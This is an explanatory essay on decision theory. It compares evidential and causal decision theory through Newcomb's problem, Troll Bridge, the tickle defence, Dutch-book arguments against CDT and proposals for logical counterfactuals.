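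By then both probabilities are 0.5, and staying is worth 5 while fleeing is worth 4. But it is strange for an agent to think Death equally likely to be in either city when it is certain of staying in Damascus and regards Death as an excellent predictor. A CDT agent that was certain of staying would expect Death in Damascus and want to leave. Neither agent now treats its choice as evidence about where Death is, but they disagree because they reached that point with different beliefs about Death's location.

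### When the predictor knows more than the agent

The tickle defence fails if a predictor has information about the choice that the agent lacks. For example, if the choice depends partly on a coin flip that the predictor can foresee, the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires doesn't make the two expectations agree. Demski worked out what this means for agents that use logical inductors.

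Both of his agents explore and have seen the results of many earlier rounds. The EDT agent scores an action by E(U | A=a). The CDT agent scores it by E(U | A=a and the agent is exploring), so each exploratory action acts as a small randomized experiment. Exploration is meant to break any connection between the action and its hidden causes.

When the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses the agent's own inductor, even the EDT version comes to take both boxes, for the same reason that Garrabrant's agent learned to take the 10. The agent's probabilities already include all the information the predictor uses, so they work as a tickle.

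If the predictor instead foresees every action, including exploratory ones, both versions take one box. The CDT version does so because, in its experiments, the prediction changes with the action as if the action caused it.

The CDT version also goes wrong in a blackmail problem, for the same reason. A researcher who can predict both the agent and a rare disaster sends a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster has happened, or the agent will pay. The disaster costs 2 and the researcher asks for 1. Paying can't prevent the disaster, so CDT is supposed to refuse. But when the agent explores after receiving the letter, it loses only 1 if it pays, because there was no disaster, and 2 if it refuses, because there was one, so it learns to pay.

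Demski later noticed that some of these agents refuse to pay after all, for what he calls a terrible reason. Suppose the disaster is much rarer than exploration, and the agent explores by doing whatever it is nearly sure it won't do. If it usually paid, almost every letter would come in a round when it was going to pay, so on seeing a letter it would become nearly certain of paying. That certainty triggers the exploration rule, and the agent refuses. The researcher foresees this and mostly sends no letter, so the agent does well, but only because it keeps expecting to pay.

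According to Demski's analysis, the two versions should give an action the same value if the agent takes it only when exploring, because both then average over the same rounds. For an action the agent takes by choice, they should agree if the world responds to it in the same way whether or not the agent was exploring. Demski proves that the two versions settle on the same behaviour when the utility depends only on the action and no two actions are worth the same. He conjectures something similar for a wider class of problems, in which the payoff also depends smoothly on the probabilities that the agent's inductor gives to its actions.

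Troll Bridge violates the condition because the troll punishes exploration. In the repeated bridge from earlier, an agent that explores in 1% of rounds and otherwise crosses by choice has a conditional expectation of about 9.9 for crossing, but an expectation of −10 for crossing while exploring. The CDT version therefore refuses to cross even without the Löbian proof. Because the troll reacts to exploration, exploratory crossings are a poor guide to what would happen if the agent crossed by choice.

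### If the facts already settle the choice

Sjölander proposes a rule under which the disagreement disappears. In his account, the expectations in EDT and CDT are averages over a population. He argues that an agent should care about its own case, so his "personal decision theory" chooses the action that would give that particular agent the most utility. In his model, a full description of an agent includes every factor that affects its action and its utility. Given that description, each action has a single outcome, and Sjölander says it makes little sense to distinguish an evidential from a causal value.

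He proves that if agents' beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through their actions, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and personal decision theory does at least as well as any rule. The second result relies on the strong assumption that the agent knows exactly what it would get from each action. A smoker, for example, would have to know whether they would get cancer. The agreement is also incomplete. A full description of the agent determines which action it takes, so conditioning on that description and a different action means conditioning on something impossible. The conditional expectation for that other action is therefore undefined, because of the same division by zero as in the five-and-ten problem, and only the counterfactual expectation exists.

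Sjölander's second condition can fail in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor may respond to the agent's decision theory. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to forecast two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. Sjölander shows that CDT earns more on average only if Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, Δ must be below 0.001. A policymaker can use this result to decide which theory to teach, but it doesn't settle what an agent facing the boxes should do.

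Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks the right rule depends on whether facts outside the agent's influence already determine its action. He starts from an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. The agent can raise its arm or keep it still, and either way it bets on the proposition Q that yesterday's state of the world and the laws rule out its raising the arm.

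| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it still | +$1 | −$10 |

Q is true exactly when the agent keeps its arm still, so keeping it still is sure to win $1 and raising it is sure to lose $1. But Q is about the past, so CDT assigns it the same probability q for both options. Raising the arm then scores 11q − 1 and keeping it still scores 11q − 10, so CDT recommends raising the arm. Kment objects that this calculation gives weight to a combination of option and truth value for Q that the agent knows to be impossible.

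Under his rule, the agent evaluates each action on the assumption that facts outside its influence leave that action possible. It should use conditional expectations if it is sure that such facts settle its choice, and counterfactual expectations if it is sure that they don't. Otherwise it should take a weighted average of the two.

To see how this works in Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent gives a 50% chance to the facts settling its choice, and thinks one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely in either case. If the facts settle the choice, there is an even chance that they rule out one-boxing. Assuming that one-boxing is possible therefore lowers the chance that they settle the choice from a half to a third, and the same goes for two-boxing. With a 99% accurate predictor, the values are

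one box: ⅓ × $990,000 + ⅔ × $500,000 ≈ $663,000

both boxes: ⅓ × $11,000 + ⅔ × $501,000 ≈ $338,000

In this example, even a 1% chance that the facts determine the choice would be enough to favour taking one box. Kment's rule is therefore less of a compromise than it sounds, at least when the prizes are so unequal. The rule also helps little with the bridge problem, because a program that knows its code and input knows that they determine its output. Under the rule, it would therefore use conditional expectations, and the Löbian proof makes the conditional expectation for crossing −10.

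The opposite view is that deliberating agents should treat their actions as evidentially independent of the past. EDT would then take both boxes, because the choice would be no evidence about what the predictor did. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* discusses the best argument Ahmed could find for this view. According to that argument, "What will I do?" and "What should I do?" are the same question for someone who is deliberating. A gambling addict's history is evidence that she will gamble tonight, but it gives her no reason to gamble. If the two questions are the same, her history can't bear on the first either.

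Ahmed rejects the argument because "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, and the gambler should ignore her history only when it expresses an intention. Schwarz adds that the questions clearly differ at the start of deliberation, and can still differ at the end if the agent doubts its own rationality. He also thinks the gambler example is irrelevant, because in Newcomb's problem the agent only has to accept that it will probably one-box if a reliable predictor has forecast that it will, and accepting this doesn't make it more inclined to one-box.

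Both conclude that the requirement is unmotivated. It is even harder to defend for a program that can read its own code, since the code is a fact about the past from which the program may be able to prove what it will do. Huttegger's proposal is more plausible because the agent has to reach independence by learning about itself, rather than being required to have it from the start.

### Is Troll Bridge the real smoking lesion?

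Demski has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", because he is dissatisfied with how the original is set up. *Troll Bridge* draws the comparison as follows:

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A lesion | An inconsistent logic |
| What it makes the agent do | Smoke | Cross |
| Harm it causes | Cancer | An explosion |
| What stops the agent | A correlation between smoking and cancer | A proof that crossing leads to an explosion |

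The bridge is the better case in one way, because the link between crossing and inconsistency follows from the agent's own code. An agent that follows EDT can doubt that the statistics about smokers apply to it, but it can't doubt that this link does. It also can't check for the inconsistency by introspection, since a consistent theory like PA can't prove its own consistency.

The tickle defence also fails on the bridge. In the smoking lesion the tickle shows that smoking is harmless, but here it rules out the action it was meant to justify. The agent that weighs risks is in danger only if it crosses because P(cross) = 0, so the natural tickle is the fact that P(cross) isn't zero. Given that fact, the troll's code makes crossing safe. But PA also proves that crossing leads to an explosion, so together these imply that if P(cross) isn't zero, the agent doesn't cross. Once the agent takes the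 tickle into account, crossing therefore has probability zero and no conditional expectation.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to the source of the correlation. Smoking and cancer are correlated before the agent starts thinking, whereas crossing and the explosion are correlated because the agent accepts the Löbian proof and so never crosses for a good reason. Someone could therefore defend EDT's use of ordinary statistics and still reject its reasoning about the bridge. Demski takes a similar position, saying that his usual defences of EDT don't work against Troll Bridge.

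Eisenstat would treat the consistency of the agent's logic as a cause of its decision, like the lesion. But Demski, trying to make EDT and CDT agree, proposed that if learning of an event would change the probability an agent gives to its own action, the agent must treat the event as an effect of the action. This rule works for a perfect predictor. On the bridge, learning that PA was inconsistent would make the agent expect to cross, so the agent would have to treat consistency as an effect of its choice. Demski agreed with a commenter that this seems to get the agent into trouble.

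His claim that a proof-based agent is a version of EDT, because it treats its actions as observations, holds up better. Suppose PA proves "if I do a, the utility is u". If an EDT agent's probabilities respect logic and it assigns positive probability to a, then E(U | A=a) = u, which is the value the proof-based agent has proven. The two differ over actions that PA proves the agent won't take, because the proof-based agent can prove any utility for them and the EDT agent has no expectation. They also differ when no utility is provable, since only the EDT agent can then use probabilities to estimate one.

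## Can an agent be made to lose money because its two expectations differ?

In 2020 Demski argued that a bookmaker can take money from an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations for an action differ, as long as the agent thinks it might take that action. He used a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one at a time and that together lose money whatever happens.

Dutch books are best known as an argument for the ordinary laws of probability. Suppose a voter gives Alice and Bob each a 40% chance of winning an election, but gives only a 70% chance that one or the other will win. She buys a $1 bet on each candidate from a bookmaker for 40 cents, and for 70 cents sells him a $1 bet that one of the two will win. Whoever wins, the payouts cancel and she loses 10 cents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, each bet is fair by her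 own probabilities, so she had no reason to refuse any of them.

### A bet on what an action is worth

Suppose an agent is choosing between actions a and b and thinks it equally likely to take either. For a, its counterfactual expectation is 10 and its conditional expectation is 4. So it must believe that a would have been worth 16 in the cases where it takes b, since 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 10. The agent chooses by its counterfactual expectations, which may be causal or logical.

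Just before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a bet that pays 10 − U if it takes a and nothing if it takes b. U is the utility from the original choice, excluding betting gains or losses. The agent values this bet as it would a bet on any other uncertain event. Conditional on taking a, it expects U to be 4 and the bet to pay 6. It has a 50% chance of taking a, so the bet is worth 3 to it, and it buys the bet for 2.

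While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 1. The agent can now combine either action with keeping or selling the bet. Let v be its counterfactual expectation for b. After subtracting the 2 that it has already paid, its options score as follows:

| | Keep the bet | Sell it back |
|---|---|---|
| Take a | 10 + 0 − 2 = 8 | 10 + 1 − 2 = 9 |
| Take b | v + 0 − 2 = v − 2 | v + 1 − 2 = v − 1 |

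If the agent were to take a, it would expect U to be 10, so it would expect the bet to pay nothing on average. If it were to take b, the bet would be void. Selling is better by 1 in both cases, so the agent sells. It bought the bet for 2 and sold it for 1, so it loses 1 whatever it does and whatever U turns out to be.

The same method works for any gap. If the conditional expectation is the higher of the two, the bookmaker reverses the bet, so that it pays U − C(U | a) instead of C(U | a) − U. Let the bookmaker sell the bet for 2d and buy it back for d. The agent accepts both trades, and loses d, whenever

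2d < P(a) · |C(U | a) − E(U | A=a)|.

The loss therefore shrinks as the action becomes less likely. With a gap of 6, d can be almost 1.5 if the agent takes action a with probability 1/2, but less than 0.03 if the probability is 1/100. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, a CDT agent that is equally likely to take one box or both would value a bet on one-boxing at $245,000 beforehand. If it gave one-boxing a probability of 1%, the bet would be worth $9,702, and at one in a million, 98 cents.

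By the traditional Dutch book standard, any sure loss, however small, is a sign of irrationality. Demski prefers the standard used for logical inductors, which allows limited losses. An agent that meets this standard could keep a large gap between its two expectations for an action it hardly ever takes. But Demski thinks the expectations should converge if the agent faces the choice repeatedly and the probability of the action stays above some fixed minimum.

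### Death in Damascus and the cosmic ray

Demski's earlier version, *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), put the bets in a different order and used Death in Damascus. A CDT traveller stays or flees with equal probability. While choosing, he thinks he has an even chance of surviving either way, so he accepts a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. Once he has acted, he is sure that Death is in the same city, so he accepts 0.5 in exchange for agreeing to pay 3 if he survives. He loses 0.5 overall. Foreseeing the second trade doesn't help him, because the bookmaker will offer it and he will accept it whether or not he took the first bet.

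The commenter Diffractor doubted that this would work in general. In Diffractor's example, a left-hand path is worth 0, a right-hand path is worth −10, and being hit by a cosmic ray subtracts another 1,000. The agent normally goes left. Its counterfactual expectation for going right is about −10, but its conditional expectation is −1,010, because if it learned that it had gone right, it would conclude that a ray had hit it. To exploit this gap, the bookmaker might charge 1 for a bet that pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit. Going right would then be worth 1, so the agent would do it on purpose. Going right would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray, and the gap would disappear before the second trade.

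Demski answered by making the first trade before the decision and keeping the bets too small to affect it. Suppose a ray has a one in a million chance of hitting. Before deciding, the agent pays one millionth of a unit of utility for a bet that pays 2 units if the agent goes right and is hit. While deciding, it sells the bet back for a tenth of a millionth, so it loses nine tenths of a millionth.

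This works if the agent goes left, since the bet then can't pay, but it doesn't quite work if the agent considers going right, because the agent would still see a one in a million chance of being hit and would value the bet at two millionths. The 2020 version fixes this by tying the payoff to U, which makes the bet worth nothing for every action the agent considers.

In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, Demski called his first version a rough sketch and asked for a general theorem. A commenter there suggested a way to take money from CDT agents without a mind-reader. Each agent in a large group says "sensible" or "exceptional", and those who say "sensible" get $1. Everyone in the majority then loses $2, and everyone in the minority gains $2. Each agent treats the others' answers as fixed and tries to be in the minority. But they all reason the same way, so they tend to give the same answer and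 lose money.

### Paying to avoid an offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe two games in which agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT) lose money by choice, even though they could walk away and lose nothing. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent gets less than it might have, but it doesn't pay to play.

In the first game, Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. Both parties believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Given that the buyer takes a particular box, it contains money only if the prediction was wrong, so he should expect

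0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

An EDT agent therefore buys nothing. But a CDT agent reasons that the boxes are already full or empty. At most one of them is empty, because the seller predicted at most one purchase. The probabilities that the two boxes are full therefore add up to at least 1, so one of the boxes is full with probability at least a half. The CDT agent expects to gain at least

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

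from that box, and buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

The second game turns this expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself in advance to refuse the boxes. He knows he will buy one on Tuesday, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose $0.25. He pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and kept his money. An EDT agent would also pay on Monday if it knew it would follow CDT on Tuesday.

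This argument is better than Demski's in one respect. The buyer pays on Monday because he foresees what he will do on Tuesday, whereas Demski's agent values the bet at 3 only if it expects to keep it. If it foresees selling the bet back for 1, it has a good reason not to pay 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that letting the buyer return a box for a small fee would fail for the same reason, since a buyer who foresaw returning the box might not buy it.

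The same method works on the agent whose expectations are 10 and 4. While it is choosing, the bookmaker will offer it a free bet that pays U − 9 if it takes a. By its counterfactual expectation, the bet adds 1 to the value of a, so it will accept the bet if it takes a. But beforehand it expects to take a with probability one half, and it expects the bet to pay 4 − 9 = −5 if it does, an average of −2.5. So it will pay 2 to stop the bookmaker from making the offer. This assumes that the offer wouldn't make the agent much more likely to take a, which is more plausible if the stakes are smaller.

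### Does the agent know what it will do?

An agent that is certain it won't take action *a* will pay nothing for a bet on *a*. If it is certain it will take *a*, its two expectations for *a* are equal. A defender of CDT can therefore say that a rational agent in Newcomb's problem knows it will take both boxes, and that CDT and EDT disagree only about the value of one-boxing.

Demski accepts that his argument doesn't apply to such an agent, but he thinks agents are rarely so sure before they have finished deciding. Accepting the reply also means giving up CDT's usual account of Death in Damascus, in which the traveller stays unsure what he will do. CDT is meant to give good advice to everyone, including people who are unsure whether they will follow it. Its own defenders rely on this when they use the smoking lesion, a case about people who seem to follow neither theory.

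Alex Mennen raised a more difficult objection in the comments on Demski's 2020 argument. Suppose the agent is uncertain only because it explores. It intends to take b, but in 1% of cases its exploration code makes it take a instead. With a gap of 6, a bet on a is worth 0.06 beforehand. The agent buys it for 0.04 and, when it takes b as intended, sells it for 0.02. But when it explores, it takes a without selling the bet, and the bet pays 6 on average. Its average gain is then

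0.01 × (6 − 0.04) − 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.04,

so the bookmaker loses money. Mennen adds that an agent that could choose whether to sell while exploring would keep the bet. Its counterfactual expectation of 10 is for taking a on purpose, so it doesn't apply to an exploratory step.

Demski replied that the agent may escape the Dutch book, but CDT still recommends selling the bet whichever action it takes, so CDT is bad advice for agents that explore. This answers a philosopher who thinks every agent should follow CDT. It is weaker evidence that Mennen's agent should change, since that agent makes money.

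Mennen also considered an agent that is unsure what it will do only because it expects to learn something before acting. By the time it acts, it knows its choice, and its expectations may have changed since it bought the bet. The agent may have no reason to sell a bet that refers to its old expectations, and it won't buy one that refers to its new expectations, because that bet could pay only if the agent took an action that looked inferior at the time. Demski answers that the argument applies only to actions that still have positive probability immediately before the decision.

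Some readers thought the agent could reasonably change its mind about the bet because considering an action tells it something new. Demski argues that the agent learns nothing, because considering an action isn't the same as knowing that it will take that action. He adds that learning something wouldn't excuse the agent. It is reasonable to buy a bet and sell it after bad news, but this agent sells the bet no matter which action it considers. If it will want to sell no matter what it learns, it shouldn't have bought the bet.

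Another commenter suggested, correctly, that CDT is only a rule for choosing, so the agent never has to believe its counterfactual expectations. But the agent can still lose money, because selling the bet is one of its choices and CDT recommends selling.

### Would the bet change the choice?

A bet that pays if the agent takes a might give it a reason to take a. A commenter therefore thought that Demski should use the probability of a given that the agent buys the bet, and that his argument only limits how far the two expectations can differ. Demski replied that the bookmaker can make the bet a thousand times smaller, and a bet that small won't affect the choice unless the two actions are almost exactly tied. He conceded that this reply wasn't completely convincing, and that actions we can influence might need different laws of probability, though he didn't know what those would be.

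He also compared the bet to one on an election in which the bettor has a vote. Dutch book arguments normally ignore such influence, and few people think that voters are exempt from the laws of probability when they bet on the result.

Levi and Wolfgang Spohn hold that a deliberating agent shouldn't have probabilities for its options. If they are right, the agent has no P(a) to use in pricing the bet. Spohn's argument starts from how people would bet on their own actions. Rabinowicz illustrates it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) with an agent that prefers B to A by 4. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 brings a net gain of 5, which makes A the better choice, so the agent takes the bet and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but brings a gain of only 2, so the agent declines it. Its willingness to bet depends on the gain rather than the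 odds, so no odds can represent its probability of doing A.

Rabinowicz objects that the agent would take the first bet only if it were confident that it would then do A. Betting on an action isn't the same as deciding to do it.

In *Deliberation does crowd out prediction*, Levi defends an argument that treats the bet and the action as a single choice. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and can buy a bet that pays $1 if it does a. It can choose to buy the bet and do a, which can't lose money at any price up to $1. If the highest price it would pay reveals its probability of doing a, it must be certain that it will do a. But Levi thinks that something an agent is certain not to do is no longer an option. So b is no longer an option, and a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. To avoid this, he denies that the agent should have probabilities for a and b while choosing between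 them.

Rabinowicz replies that what the agent would pay for the bet together with action a doesn't show what it would pay for the bet alone. A driver stuck behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without changing lanes. Levi answers that the agent controls both whether it takes the bet and whether it does a, so it can't be in doubt about doing a after taking the bet. If it were in doubt, it would be predicting its action instead of choosing it.

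Even if Levi is right, his argument doesn't protect the buyer in the two-day game. Levi allows people to give probabilities to their later choices, just as they do to other people's choices, and the buyer needs only a prediction about Tuesday to evaluate Monday's offer. Demski's first bet also comes before the choice, although Levi could say that the agent is already deliberating by then. Spohn seems to have considered extending the ban to future choices. Rabinowicz finds this worrying because people could then never predict what they will do. He suggests measuring such probabilities by imagining bets that the agent forgets as soon as it makes them, so that they can't influence its later choice. Demski's agent could price its bet this way, but it would have to remember the bet to sell it back.

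*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a weaker thesis, that it isn't always possible to predict a free agent's choice, even if the agent uses no randomness and the predictor has full information about it. This would help Demski's argument, because an agent that couldn't always predict itself would often have the uncertainty that the argument requires. It could also be a problem for the seller of boxes, who has to predict the buyer.

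### Escaping the seller

But the seller doesn't have to be very good at predicting. Suppose she is right only 51% of the time about which box the buyer takes, and puts $2.02 in the other one. A CDT buyer who thinks each box has an even chance of being full expects to gain 1 cent. On average he loses about 1 cent, because the box he takes is full only 49% of the time. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that most people don't choose randomly enough to avoid being predicted this well. By October 2020, an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic program can't avoid being predicted by a seller who can read its source code.

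A buyer with a coin could make himself unpredictable, but under CDT tossing it is never strictly better than choosing the better-looking box. The seller can also punish coin tosses by emptying both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so under CDT the buyer should not toss it. He instead buys a box without tossing and can expect to lose money.

Requiring the choice to be ratifiable doesn't help either. A buyer who has settled on one box thinks the other is probably full and would rather buy that one. If he has settled on buying neither, he thinks both are probably full, so he would rather buy one. No option is ratifiable unless he can randomize, for example by flipping a coin.

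Another idea is to follow on Tuesday the plan CDT would have chosen on Monday. This avoids paying the $0.20, but it makes no difference when there is only one decision, so the buyer still loses money on average in the first game. It also makes the right choice depend on irrelevant earlier decisions. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the plan CDT would have chosen on Thursday, she takes one box, because her plan could still have influenced the scan at that point. If she had no decision to make about the peppermint, her first decision would come on Saturday, after the scan, and she would take both boxes.

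Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about letting the buyer use several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the least favourable set. Each box is probably empty under one of the sets, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is $1,000 better under every set. This keeps the main idea of CDT but gives up the usual assumption of a single set of probabilities.

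### Is the loss a fault in CDT?

Schwarz defends CDT against a similar Dutch book by Arif Ahmed. An agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing costs $1 if a reliable predictor forecast that the agent would press, and pays $1 if the predictor forecast that it wouldn't. Afterwards the agent can bet that the forecast was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. Ahmed assumes that the agent will take the bet:

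| | Forecast: press | Forecast: don't press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |

If the agent thinks the predictor more likely than not forecast pressing, it seems that under CDT it should press and accept a sure loss. Schwarz replies that this belief shouldn't stay fixed during deliberation. As the agent comes to favour not pressing, it becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw this. Pressing and not pressing may both be stable, meaning that an agent that has settled on either wouldn't want to switch. An agent that follows Schwarz's version of CDT chooses the better of the two, which is not pressing, and expects to win $0.50.

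Deliberation also protects the agent from Demski's bet when it leaves the agent certain what it will do, because the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for that action are then equal. Deliberation doesn't help in Adversarial Offer, where the buyer has no stable choice.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, also relies on beliefs changing during deliberation to answer a dilemma devised by Adam Elga and Ahmed. In the dilemma, an agent is confident of a theory about the laws of nature and faces two problems. In one, the agent bets for or against the theory. The other is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the theory and the past replace the predictor. Elga proves that no single set of starting probabilities lets CDT both bet on the theory and take the extra money in the Newcomb problem. Fusco replies that the agent can evaluate the two problems with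 different probabilities, because its beliefs about its own action change as it deliberates.

The reply is less useful against Demski's argument, because both of its trades belong to the same decision. If the agent's beliefs changed between the trades, the bookmaker could wait until they had settled. The agent might then know what it was going to do, but if it was still undecided, the bookmaker could make it lose money.

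Another defence is to accept the losses but deny that they show a mistake. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses another of Ahmed's examples, in which an agent first chooses one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw its choice. CDT can lead it to take one box and bet that the prediction was right, although taking both boxes and betting that it was wrong would pay $50 more whatever the prediction was. Schwarz says the agent should treat its later choice like somebody else's, because it can't control that choice now. Two people who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma also do worse than if both had cooperated, but that doesn't show that either chose badly.

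Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a decision theory may give different advice at different times. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to one box before the predictor examines the agent and taking both boxes afterwards. EDT's advice changes similarly if both boxes are transparent and the agent sees what is in them. In each case, the agent loses its influence or gains new evidence in between. Neither happens between Monday and Tuesday in their second game, where the buyer's view of the purchase changes only because the purchase has become his current choice. Schwarz thinks this change in control is a good reason to evaluate the purchase differently, while Oesterheld and Conitzer think CDT is wrong to do so.

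Schwarz had already defended CDT in a game where its followers always lose. In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, two players each decide whether to open a box and also buy a bet that looks favourable. If both follow CDT, they open their boxes and lose $5 each, whichever way a coin lands. If both left their boxes shut, each would gain $5 on average. But whatever the other player does, opening the box is $10 better on average, so Schwarz thinks it is the right choice. This is the usual argument for defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and people who reject it in that case are unlikely to accept Schwarz's defence.

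*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) attributes CDT's losses to the weight it gives to outcomes that the agent knows are impossible. The paper uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a coin toss decides whether Beauty wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Thirders" think she should give heads a probability of one third when she wakes, and "halfers" think she should give it one half. An earlier Dutch book worked against halfers who follow CDT, and the one in this paper works against thirders who follow CDT.

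### Which expectation should the agent change?

In Demski's argument, a bookmaker can profit from the gap whichever expectation is higher. The agent can avoid the loss by using counterfactual expectations that equal its conditional ones, so the argument doesn't show that EDT is right. Demski once took the need for equality as a reason to prefer EDT, since a counterfactual rule seems unnecessary if it always gives the same values as conditional expectations. He later gave up that view because EDT fails on Troll Bridge, and he proposed keeping the two expectations distinct but equal in value.

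The requirement also covers only actions with positive probability, which leaves a counterfactual rule free to value the others.

Making the two expectations match creates a problem for logical decision theories, which many people like for recommending one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Even EDT takes both boxes there when the predictor knows no more than the agent does about what the agent will do. Demski calls it unfortunate that a logical decision theory must then either take both boxes too or remain vulnerable to his bet.

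## Can counterfactuals be kept separate and still match the conditionals?

Demski thinks they can. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he proposes that an agent should work out its counterfactual expectations independently of its conditional ones. A bookmaker can't exploit the agent as long as the two kinds of expectation agree in the situations it faces. The expectations may still differ inside a proof, where the agent supposes something that turns out to be false. Demski thinks this difference is enough to let the agent cross the bridge.

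An easier way to get an agent across the bridge is to let it reason logically but a little loosely, so that a proved sentence doesn't quite reach probability 1. The agent may then happen to escape the Löbian proof. Demski finds this unprincipled. Anyone who has seen the proofs can take money from such an agent without risk, so every other consideration favours tightening its beliefs, and he sees no good reason to make an exception for the bridge. He wants an agent that fully respects logic and still crosses.

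### Which step of the bridge proof fails

We can change the agent that weighs risks so that it takes the action with the higher counterfactual expectation. These expectations happen to be +10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Its probabilities still respect logic. It doesn't need the chicken rule, because it has a counterfactual expectation even for an action with probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. As before, φ is the sentence "if the agent crosses, U = −10".

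1. Suppose PA proves φ. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing is then −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. In the earlier proofs, no agent would choose to cross after a proof of φ, so the crossing showed that something had gone wrong, and the troll blew up the bridge.
3. This agent has an ordinary reason to cross. Its counterfactual expectation for crossing is +10, and the proof of φ hasn't changed that.
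4. So the crossing implies nothing about the consistency of PA, and PA can't conclude that the bridge blows up.

The proof breaks at the step from "PA proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't choose to cross". Without that step, PA can't prove □φ → φ, so Löb's theorem gives no proof of φ, and the conditional expectation doesn't fall to −10. The agent crosses by choice, and its conditional expectation for crossing is +10, the same as its counterfactual expectation, ignoring the slight chance that PA is inconsistent. The two expectations differ only on the supposition that PA proves φ, and PA doesn't prove it.

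Demski offers this as a proof of concept. He picked the agent's counterfactual expectations by hand and checked that they caused no trouble. The harder problem is to find a rule that would lead an agent to such expectations by itself.

### A troll that punishes the mismatch

The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses while its counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing differ. The Löbian argument then works again. Suppose PA proves φ, so that the conditional expectation is −10. If the agent crosses, its counterfactual expectation must be above 0, so the two differ and the troll blows up the bridge. φ is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. An agent that still has a counterfactual expectation of +10 will cross, and the troll will blow up the bridge.

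Demski replies that this troll punishes anyone who decides differently from EDT. Since EDT doesn't cross, nobody can cross safely, so by his tests this isn't a real Troll Bridge.

This reply is correct, but it creates a problem. Demski also says that a troll is fair only if it punishes reasons that the theory's own supporters would call dumb, and this troll seems to meet that standard. He has argued that an agent makes a mistake if its counterfactual and conditional expectations differ for an action it might take, and here they differ by 20. If the right response to this troll is to stay, the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing has to fall to −10 once it finds the proof. On the original bridge, that expectation has to remain at +10 even when the agent supposes that such a proof exists. The proposal doesn't explain how the agent would tell the two cases apart.

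### Between two theories of counterfactuals

Eisenstat first presented Troll Bridge as an argument for counterfactual rules. Demski resisted it for a long time because nobody could say which logical counterfactuals were correct. He gradually came to think the argument didn't depend on answering that question.

His analogy is with probability theory. People still disagree about which beliefs a reasoner should start with, but the founders of the theory made progress by leaving that to the individual and asking only which sets of beliefs are consistent. For example, if rain has probability 0.3, no rain must have probability 0.7. On the subjective theory of counterfactuals, many different counterfactual beliefs can likewise be reasonable, and the task is to find the few rules that all of them must obey.

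Demski calls the most liberal version permissive. It adds a new kind of sentence to the agent's language, C(A|B), meaning "if B were true, A would be true", where A and B can be any sentences. It has one basic axiom:

C(A|B) ∧ B → A,

where ∧ means "and". If the counterfactual holds and B is in fact true, then A is true as well. This is much like the statisticians' consistency assumption. It means that an agent can test a counterfactual about an action by taking the action. The axiom puts no limit on what the agent believes about actions it doesn't take.

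A permissive agent always takes the action that looks best counterfactually. It has no chicken rule or forced exploration. It experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk or effort, so it never has to press a button that it thinks might destroy the world. The theory can include further axioms if they are weak enough to let a reasonable agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Demski rejects the permissive theory because it allows the gaps between counterfactual and conditional expectations that his bookmaker exploits. Eisenstat favoured something like it for a while, but later accepted the betting argument.

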